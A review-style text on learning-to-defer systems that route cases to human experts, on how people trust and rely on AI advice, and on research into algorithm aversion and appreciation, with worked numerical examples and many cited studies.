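With several experts, the optimal rule is to pick the one most likely to be right about the case and defer to her if her chance of being right is at least as high as the model's top probability. Adding an expert can't make this ideal rule worse, since the new expert need never be picked, but Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding one can make a trained system worse.

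The extra-class trick causes this problem. With one expert, the total in the earlier example was 1.85, and the gap between the scores for "clear" and "pneumonia" was 0.32. With eight experts who are each right 85% of the time, the total is 1 + 8 × 0.85 = 7.8, and the gap shrinks to 0.08, so the classifier has more trouble learning which label is correct. Liu and colleagues' remedy credits only one expert per training case, the one the model rates highest among those who got it right. The total then never exceeds 2, however many experts there are.

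They tested this with real annotators' labels. On MiceBone, a set of microscope images, going from two annotators to eight raised the standard system's error rate from 15.2% to 16.7%. With the remedy, it fell from 15.2% to 13.4%. On another set, Chaoyang, errors still rose with the remedy, but from 1.2% to 2.0% instead of from 1.3% to 3.4%. A version built on a different loss did improve as annotators joined. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* for replacing the shared set of scores with a separate output for each expert.

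Using several experts also makes training data more expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that standard methods need every expert's answer on every training case, and proposes asking only some experts about each case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a rejector. The model produces a shortlist of plausible labels, and the system picks the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. If the shortlist is "pneumonia" and "fluid", a radiologist's skill at spotting fractures doesn't affect the choice.

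### What the methods assume about the expert

Most of these methods need the expert's answer and the true label for the same cases, and that label often comes from other experts. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that a panel of three or more radiologists could provide it for chest X-rays. The system would then learn when a radiologist agrees with the panel, which may not be the same as when she is right.

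The methods also usually assume that the expert will perform as she did in the records. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's own system takes account of how far into a session the expert is and whether her recent answers were correct. In a test that replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs, it raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points compared with a rejector that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

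Most of the benefit came from the pattern learned in training, and recent answers mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern. But the system can observe the expert only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check whether she has.

Expert time is also limited, so Mozannar and colleagues cap the share of cases that the system may defer. Under a cap, the system should defer the cases where the expert's advantage over the model is largest, rather than every case where she is better. A case with the expert at 0.90 and the model at 0.60 should take priority over one with the expert at 0.85 and the model at 0.80.

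A cap on deferrals counts every deferral equally, although the hundredth case of the day may tire a radiologist more than the tenth. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model an expert whose accuracy rises as she warms up and then falls with each further case. The best rule then has to take later cases into account, and may give the model a case that the expert would handle better now so that she is less tired for a harder one later. The study simulated both the experts and their fatigue curves.

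The hardest assumption to check is that experts stay as accurate when they receive only the cases a model finds difficult. The readers in the CoDoC records had worked through ordinary screening lists, and Mou and colleagues' annotators had labelled both easy and hard photographs. Deferral would change the mix of cases. If 10 women in a thousand have cancer and the system defers 100 women, including 8 of those 10, the share with cancer among the reader's cases rises from 1% to 8%. The reader might become more alert or raise more false alarms. She would also know that the model had been unsure about every case on her list, which is itself a kind of advice. She might work more slowly and carefully, or tire sooner without any easy cases. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may depend on difficulty, but they leave this out of their model. An accuracy figure from a full caseload could therefore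 be too high or too low, and a hospital would need to measure accuracy again after introducing deferral.

### When the person decides what to delegate

In the reverse arrangement, a person chooses when to let the AI act. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team picked two AI agents for each round from a pool of 16. The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

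In one type of question, a moderator read out clues that got easier, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. A wrong interruption lost points and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could "mute" an agent between questions, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. They had to decide without seeing the agent's next answer. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately.

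Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Together they captured an estimated 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight, although nobody can know whether a human would have answered correctly if a muted agent hadn't spoken first. The remaining team, a strong one, muted its agents too readily and missed out on points. Teams judged agents mainly by their recent accuracy, so they often had to see an agent fail before muting it. Only 9% of mutings came at the best moment; 73% came too late and 18% too early.

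A team also couldn't mute an agent for one question and bring it back for the next, whereas a trained rejector makes a separate choice for each case. But the players needed no labelled records of their own past answers. They could start with agents they knew nothing about and form a rough idea of each one's strengths within a few rounds.

The tournament's other type of question used advice instead of delegation. Players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, and then gave a final one. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an agent picked at random. The questions were different, so these figures don't show that advice works better than muting. But players could compare an agent's answer with their own and with the other agent's before deciding whether to use it, which they couldn't do when muting an agent.

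## Trust, and how it differs from reliance

When the quiz players muted an AI agent, they stopped relying on it, but they may still have trusted it. A team could think well of an agent but mute it because the players knew the subject better. Researchers can count how often teams mute an agent, but they have to infer trust, and they do not all define it the same way.

### What counts as trust

Most definitions start from trust between people. In 1995 the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They distinguished this willingness from actually taking the risk. They traced it partly to how much ability (competence at the task), benevolence (good will towards the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to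 principles that this person accepts) the other party seems to have. A fund salesman may be skilled and honest about his commission but lack benevolence, caring little what happens to a client's savings.

Good will has no clear meaning for a cockpit alarm, so in 2004 John Lee and Katrina See adapted the scheme for automation. They define trust as the expectation of help towards one's goals, as described earlier, but add that the person must be vulnerable as well as uncertain. In their account, trust rests on the system's performance (how well it does the task), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). A nurse can trust an alarm because of its record without knowing how it works. A saver can rate a bank chatbot's market knowledge highly and still doubt its purpose, because the bank built it to sell the bank's own funds.

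People respond to signs of good will, even from software. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* describes research that compared investment advice from an AI with advice from a romantic partner. Participants' final decisions depended more on whether they felt the adviser cared about their financial well-being than on how skilled they thought the adviser was at analysing data. Giving the AI a name reduced people's aversion to it.

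Trust is an attitude of the user, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, and either can change without the other. Giving an adviser a name, for example, may change how much users trust it but does not improve its advice. Alon Jacovi and colleagues (2021) call a system trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if it can maintain the behaviour that the contract specifies. A model may be trustworthy for finding fluid in the lungs on adults' X-rays but not on children's.

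Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is whether the user's trust would change if someone made the system better or worse at what the user trusts it to do. For example, a patient might put a model's accuracy at 90% because its screen carries the hospital's logo, and the model might happen to be right 90% of the time. His trust matches the model's reliability but is unwarranted, since he would have trusted a model that guessed at random if it carried the same logo. He could get warranted trust from the model's results on past cases, or from seeing that it reasons in a way he accepts. Past results can mislead him if new cases differ from old ones, as can an inaccurate account of the model's reasoning.

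### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See also described three aspects of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. A radiologist who expects a model to be right 95% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, trusts it too much. Resolution is how sharply trust changes when the system's capability changes. If a new scanner cuts the model's accuracy from 90% to 60% and the radiologist lowers her expectation only from 85% to 80%, her trust has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. She might trust the model to detect fluid but not fractures, or trust it in general but not this morning, when it keeps mistaking chest drains for tumours.

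A person's trust can be calibrated on average but too high for some cases and too low for others. Suppose a model reads 100 X-rays, 60 of standing patients and 40 taken at the bedside. It is right on 90% of the standing images and 65% of the bedside ones, so it reads 54 + 26 = 80 correctly. A radiologist expects it to be right on 70% of the standing images and 95% of the bedside ones, which is also 42 + 38 = 80. Her overall expectation is correct, but she trusts the model more on the bedside images, where it is less accurate.

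This mistake can make her less accurate than she would be without the model. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on either kind of image by herself, and adopts the model's answer whenever she expects it to be more accurate than her own. She follows it on the bedside images and gets 26 right, and ignores it on the standing ones and gets 48 right, for a total of 74. Working alone, she would have got 80. If her trust had matched the model's accuracy on each kind of image, she would have followed it only on the standing ones and got 32 + 54 = 86. A survey question about the model's overall accuracy would not detect the problem.

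### When trust and reliance come apart

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust works well for a judge who distrusts a risk score but bases sentences on it because there is no alternative. The judge has to accept the risk of using the score, which is different from being willing to accept it. To learn what the judge thinks of the score, an observer would have to see what the judge does when there is a choice.

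Checking advice is harder to classify. A pharmacist might believe that a model's dosage advice is right 99% of the time and still verify every dose. If a check takes one minute and a wrong dose does as much harm as 500 lost minutes, the expected harm from each unchecked dose equals five lost minutes, so checking makes sense even though she thinks the model is nearly always right. By Lee and See's definition she trusts the model, since she expects it to help. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, she trusts it only if she would be willing to act on its advice without being able to check it. Her reliance is partial, because she starts from the model's dose but doesn't accept it until she has checked it.

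When a radiologist and a model both call a lung clear, she may have reached that diagnosis on her own. The model's advice could still make her more confident, so that she skips a follow-up scan she would otherwise have ordered. She would then have relied on the model in deciding about the scan, and a study that recorded only her diagnosis would miss this.

### How researchers measure trust

One of the most widely used trust questionnaires dates from 2000. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury developed it by studying which words people associate with trust and distrust. It has five statements of distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven of trust, such as "The system is reliable". People rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"), and researchers commonly reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

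The average can be hard to interpret. One statement is about familiarity with the system, not trust. Averaging also treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, although some later analyses found that they form two separate scales. A newcomer with no grounds for either might answer 1 throughout. Her average would be (5 × 7 + 7 × 1) / 12 = 3.5, close to the 4 that a long-time user with mixed feelings would get by marking the midpoint every time.

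Behavioural measures of reliance include the weight of advice, how often people check an answer, and which adviser they choose. These often disagree with trust questionnaires, partly because reliance also depends on people's confidence in their own ability. In 1994 Lee and Neville Moray found that people running a simulated pasteurisation plant tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control. Two operators who trusted the automation equally could therefore behave differently. Workload, stakes and the effort of checking also affect reliance.

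Questionnaires also tend to cover a whole system, or AI in general, while each act of reliance concerns one piece of advice. The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in the 1970s that general attitudes predict specific actions poorly. Someone who thinks AI is bad for society can accept a chatbot's suggestion about index funds without contradicting themselves. The timing of the questions also matters. Munjal Desai and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate their trust in a robot while they were operating it. The ratings fell after early failures, but questionnaires at the end of the run did not show this drop.

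Higher trust doesn't always bring more influence. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants made a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, discussing it with another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Yet donation decisions did not differ between the groups, including the one that received no advice. How much to give depends largely on personal values, so participants may have seen little reason to defer to any adviser.

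### Preferring human advice but following the AI's

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes found the opposite mismatch in a study in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), describes its three experiments, which involved more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a human or AI adviser for investment tasks with a judge-advisor design, in which participants could win or lose real money.

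In all three experiments, AI advice influenced people about as much as human advice. In the one that also examined trust, people who trusted AI less had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that barely affect how they judge a particular recommendation. Kappes sees a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Concern about AI is growing in Britain and the United States while more people use it, and young people use it more than older people but view it more negatively.

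*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), an earlier account of the research, describes two experiments of this design, probably two of the three. In the first, 138 people made 32 investments each, and in the second, 578 people made 26 each. The average weight of advice in the first was 0.43, a little above the 0.3 to 0.4 that is usual for advice between people.

Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), and the average was 56.8, only slightly on the human side. A preference this mild might have little effect, but people with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred. It is therefore too broad to say, as Musso suggested in a 2024 conference abstract also called *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, that preferring advice and using it are independent of each other. Participants'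 stated intention to take advice from each source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did, which fits Ajzen and Fishbein's point about specific attitudes.

Assigning advisers at random also removes the choice of whom to ask, which is probably where a preference for humans matters most. Someone who would give an AI's advice full weight after seeing it may never ask for it. A stated preference could therefore predict acceptance fairly well but reliance poorly.

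Other evidence suggests that attitudes affect reliance, at least sometimes. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to act on it, but considered AI advice equally valid when they were only evaluating it. They were more open to AI when the stakes were low, and an investment game has low stakes compared with a pension. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) studied guidance from AI and from humans in a task with real and synthetic faces. According to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*, AI tools may more easily mislead people who view AI favourably. Perhaps attitudes have more influence when people have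 little else to judge the advice by.

Musso and Kappes did not test whether the investment advice was accurate, so their results can't show whether participants were right to follow it. The results do suggest that disliking AI gives little protection against a chatbot that gives bad advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested such a chatbot in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but less effectively. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken the chatbot's influence, although the disclosure gave participants a good reason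 to doubt its purpose. They may have trusted the chatbot less and followed it anyway, or not understood what the disclosure meant.

### First impressions, errors and repair

People form expectations of a system before they use it, based on its reputation, its appearance and their general readiness to trust machines. In 2003 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues studied people who used an automated aid to search photographs for camouflaged soldiers. Participants initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid. Research on why people refuse algorithms also describes this reaction.

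Poornima Madhavan and colleagues found in 2006 that people lost more trust in an aid when it failed on cases they found easy. This is reasonable if the same cases are easy for people and machines, but often they aren't. A model that misses an obvious fracture may still be excellent at detecting fluid, and a user whose trust is specific to each task would lower it only for fractures.

An early error should lower a user's estimate of a system's accuracy more than a late one, but the difference should fade as she sees more answers. Suppose she expects the system to be right 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it get nine out of ten answers right. If its first real answer is wrong, her estimate should fall to 9 out of 11, or 82%. If the next 90 are right, it should climb to 99 out of 101, or 98%. She would also have finished at 98% if the error had come last. The order of the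 answers therefore shouldn't affect her final estimate if the system stays the same, but if the system changes, recent answers should count for more than early ones.

Mahsan Nourani, Joanie King and Eric Ragan (2020) showed people an image classifier with constant accuracy and placed its errors at either the beginning or the end. Domain experts who saw the errors early trusted the classifier less for the rest of the session, while experts who saw correct answers first adjusted their trust as they went along. People without domain knowledge couldn't recognise the errors, so the errors didn't lower their trust and they over-relied on the classifier.

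Trust can also lag behind events. In an earlier pasteurisation experiment (1992), Lee and Moray found that trust declined gradually after a fault and took time to recover. Good experiences can raise trust too. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people felt more positively about an AI's ethical advice once they saw how good it could be. However, results can mislead when luck plays a large part. A fund a chatbot recommended may rise in its first month for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice.

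After an error, a developer can apologise, explain what went wrong or fix the fault. Peter Kim and colleagues compared apologies with denials in a 2004 study of trust between people. Apologies worked better when the offence showed a lack of competence, and denials worked better when it showed a lack of integrity. One explanation is that people think a single dishonest act reveals more about character than a single incompetent one, so admitting to it damages trust more. Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling people why an automated aid might err increased their trust in it and their reliance on it, even when this was unwarranted.

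Repairing trust therefore helps only when the user trusts the system less than its reliability justifies. Fixing the system lowers its error rate, which an apology does not, and also makes the user's experience of the old version out of date. Chatbot providers replace their models so often that a user's memory of last year's mistakes may be a poor guide to the current version. Memories of past successes can also mislead, since an update that removes one kind of error may introduce another.

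## Why people accept or refuse AI advice

Whether people use an AI system depends on more than trust. A nurse may trust a diagnostic program but not use it because it takes ten minutes to start. Accepting a system is also different from accepting its advice. A clerk may open a program every morning because his manager expects it, but reject half of what it recommends.

### Deciding to use a system

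Research on acceptance began with office software. In 1989 Fred Davis proposed the technology acceptance model, in which people's decision to take up a new program depends largely on whether they believe it would improve their performance at work (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). Davis surveyed 152 users of four programs in two studies. Usefulness correlated more strongly with use (0.63 and 0.85) than ease of use did (0.45 and 0.59). Ease seemed to matter mainly because people found easier programs more useful.

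In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and two colleagues combined this model with seven others into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT. Under UTAUT, people's intention to use a system depends on how much they expect it to help, how much effort they expect it to take, and whether people who matter to them think they should use it. Actual use depends on that intention and on practical support. A radiologist might intend to use an X-ray model because it is accurate and her head of department recommends it, but rarely use it because it doesn't work with the hospital's image viewer. Age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary affect how much each factor matters.

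The same beliefs predict intentions to use AI. Sage Kelly and colleagues reviewed 60 studies in 2023 and found that people more often intended to use AI when they thought it useful and easy to use, and when they trusted it. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people, also lists an AI's capability among the main influences on acceptance. It treats AI as a tool and as an agent that makes some decisions itself, a role the older models didn't have to cover.

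However, these models predict what people say they will do better than what they do. Davis measured use by asking people how much they used a program or expected to use it. In 2010 Mark Turner and colleagues reviewed 79 studies and found that stated intentions were more likely to correlate with actual use than usefulness and ease of use were. Even intentions are an imperfect guide. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in which researchers had changed people's intentions, and found that intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average but behaviour by only 0.36. Questionnaires can also inflate the correlation between usefulness and intentions, because someone who has just ticked "agree" for "this system is useful" will probably tick it again for "I intend to use this system".

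### How many people use AI at work

The polling company Gallup found that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% every day. Some may be using it on their own initiative. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's second-quarter figures, in which 52% of employees used AI but only 47% said their organisation had introduced AI tools, and another fifth didn't know whether it had.

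Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the question asked. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked only about using AI to produce goods and services. Widening the question to any business function raised the share from about 10% to about 18%, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. The share then rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use is higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7% over the last six surveys, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

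Other counts are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. That figure seems to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, who may take up new software sooner than most. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

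None of these figures measures trust. A business can count as a user even if its staff check every answer, and an employee can use a chatbot daily for first drafts that she rewrites completely. A bus driver may trust the same chatbot fully but have little use for it at work. Uptake also rises when an employer buys licences or makes a tool compulsory, whatever the staff think of its answers.

### Losing confidence after an error

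*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Researchers now also use the term when people give the same advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people used details from real applications to forecast how business students had done relative to their classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same details. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, a second saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

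The model's practice forecasts were off by about 23 points on average, and the participants' by about 27. Relying on the model would have earned the average participant $1.78 instead of $1.38, yet people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. They found it again when people chose between the model and another participant, rather than between the model and themselves.

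Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the people who saw the model do better still chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen its forecasts.

Errors seemed to reduce people's confidence more when the model made them. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only its forecasts. People who had seen only their own forecasts were not significantly less confident in themselves than the control group. When participants were equally confident in the model and the human, most chose the human.

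Unrealistic expectations may explain part of this. In one study, people who hadn't seen any forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right. Some loss of confidence was reasonable, but it didn't justify switching to a worse forecaster. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. In 2021 Benedikt Berger and colleagues found that showing people that an algorithm could learn made them more willing to rely on it after it made a mistake.

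### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would be more willing to use a statistical model if they could adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to forecast school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles.

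In a later experiment with 816 people, participants were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. The model was chosen by 47% of those who couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. Those who chose the model didn't use the full adjustment allowed, and with a limit of 10 they moved the forecasts by 5 percentiles on average. People who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model.

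Unlimited changes worked less well. In the airline task, letting people overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount made them more willing to use the model, but they were no more accurate than people who couldn't change any forecasts. A developer who wants both acceptance and accuracy should therefore limit the size of each change, if the model is more accurate than its users. But a cap of 2 percentiles would stop a teacher from correcting a forecast for a student she knew had been ill during the test, a case like the professor with the broken leg in Meehl's example.

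Participants in these experiments chose whether to use the model before they had seen it perform. In a fourth experiment, participants used it for ten forecasts and learned how well they had done before choosing again. Dietvorst and colleagues report that people who had been able to adjust the model were more tolerant of its errors and more willing to keep using it.

### Giving an algorithm more weight than a person

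*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite of aversion. In a judge-advisor design, participants relied more on identical advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" averaged earlier participants' estimates.

| Task | Participants | Weight of "algorithm" advice | Weight of "human" advice |
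|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' places in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the human advice more weight.

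People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm that averaged 314 participants' estimates. They gave the single participant's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. An average of 314 estimates is so much more accurate than a single estimate that people should have adopted the algorithm's advice almost completely.

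The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, people who hadn't seen the model forecast also tended to prefer it or were roughly indifferent. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without practice forecasts, 88% of people chose the algorithm's forecasts over another participant's, but only 66% chose them over their own. Participants were more confident in their own forecasts than in another person's, while their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, so some apparent aversion to algorithms may be overconfidence.

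Just reading about a model's errors might also put people off. In the 2018 version of the airline task, where the researchers stated the model's average error, only 47% chose the unchangeable model over their own forecasts, compared with 66% in Logg's experiment. The experiments differed in other ways, such as how many forecasts the choice covered, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Experts and lay people

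Logg and colleagues also compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals, most of whom worked on national security for the US government. Both groups guessed a person's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. Lay people gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

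Experts should usually move less than lay people do, because their first estimates are better. If two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

best weight = (own typical error)² / [(own typical error)² + (advice's typical error)²]

Suppose the advice is typically off by 10 points. An expert who is typically off by 5 should give it a weight of 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, while a lay person who is typically off by 20 should give it 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. Both would be behaving sensibly, although the expert would look much more stubborn.

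However, the professionals' caution didn't make them more accurate. The professionals were about as accurate as the lay group when the advice came from people. When it came from the algorithm, the lay group was more accurate because it used the advice more. But this result rests on only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The direction of the result is believable, but its size could easily change with different questions.

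Other research suggests experts resist advice in general. Logg and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which practising lawyers gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating verdicts. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Hal Arkes and others, in which people who knew more about the subject used a helpful statistical rule less and performed worse. But professionals can also make the opposite mistake and follow automated suggestions too readily.

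### Capability and the need for personal treatment

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer a broader explanation for the conflicting results. They propose that people prefer AI to a human when the AI seems more capable than people at the task and the task doesn't seem to need treatment tailored to the individual. Otherwise, people prefer the human.

To test this, they pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated each of 93 kinds of decision on both conditions. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the gap between the average responses to AI and to humans, measured in standard deviations, and is positive when people favour AI. It was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the AI is more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the human about 58% of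 the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

Qin and colleagues also give separate figures for each combination of conditions, after removing eight outliers:

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than people | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI doesn't seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

On average, thinking that AI is more capable is not enough to make people prefer it. When they think it is less capable, the need for personal treatment makes little difference. Results vary widely between studies. Even when people think AI is more capable and see no need for personal treatment, 80% of new studies should have a d between −0.14 and 0.67, where negative values indicate mild aversion to AI.

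Forecasting a product's sales fits the account well. The task is statistical and doesn't involve anyone's personal circumstances, and MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI's forecasts to a person's. Skin cancer diagnosis also fits, because AI can match or beat doctors but patients want someone to consider their individual case. The evidence is thinner here, because only 27 effect sizes cover tasks where AI is highly capable and people have a high need for personal treatment.

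Job applications are harder to classify. MIT Sloan points out that a recruiter may see sorting CVs as an impersonal chore that software does better, while an applicant sees the same task as very personal. Averaging coders' ratings can't represent both views. The theory can still explain each reaction, but predicting one requires asking the people concerned what they think the task requires. Otherwise almost any refusal could count as evidence that the person wanted personal treatment.

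The theory also fits the 2015 experiments fairly well. Seeing errors lowered people's confidence in the model, and people who were equally confident in both forecasters mostly chose the human. But the drop in confidence doesn't fully explain why people who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often. In one study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

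### The fear of being treated as an average case

Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge tested the wish for personal treatment in 2019. They offered about 200 business students a free assessment of their stress levels. Of those told a doctor would make the diagnosis, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those told a computer would. The researchers had told both groups that the doctor or computer was right in 82% to 85% of past cases.

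In another experiment, participants chose between a human and a computer that were equally accurate at diagnosing skin cancer. Those who saw themselves as more different from other people preferred the human more strongly. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is special about one's own case. Resistance disappeared when people were choosing for someone else, when the researchers described the computer's care as personalised, or when the computer only supported a doctor who made the decision. A patient who rejects diagnosis by AI may therefore accept a dermatologist using the same program.

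People may have welcomed an algorithm's advice about romance partly because they were choosing for others rather than themselves. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* repeats a suggestion that Logg's participants made judgements about other people, while participants in much of the research on aversion decided for themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the 2015 studies were also forecasting other people's results.

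### Whether the task seems subjective

Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) proposed that people avoid algorithms for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending a date, and accept them for tasks that seem objective, such as analysing data. Their six studies included two online field studies with over 56,000 participants. People became more willing to use an algorithm when the researchers presented the task as more objective or the algorithm as more humanlike in how it understands emotion.

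The idea that people avoid algorithms for subjective tasks overlaps with the capability account, since they may think algorithms are bad at those tasks. Qin and colleagues had coders rate how far each decision involved emotions and logical reasoning, and neither rating explained when people preferred AI. For emotional tasks at which AI seemed more capable than people, the effect size (d) was 0.18, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero but well above the −0.50 for other emotional tasks. Emotion alone therefore seems a poor explanation for refusal.

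Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026) pooled experiments on tourism and found that aversion to AI depended on the setting, according to a summary by NUAA, a university in Nanjing. The aversion was stronger in luxury settings and weaker in standardised hotels. In highly embarrassing situations, people could prefer AI because they didn't feel that it was judging them.

### A shrinking aversion

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades of consumer research. On average, people were slightly averse to AI (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a random response to the AI would be more favourable than a random response to the alternative about 44% of the time. Aversion was stronger in areas such as transport and public safety than in business and management. It has weakened over time, especially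 when people judge an AI's competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years.

More realistic studies also found smaller effects. Perhaps people who imagine an AI doctor think mostly about the fact that it is an AI, while people who use a real service also consider its price, speed and answers. This fits the investment experiments described earlier, in which people said they preferred a human adviser but followed AI advice about as much as human advice.

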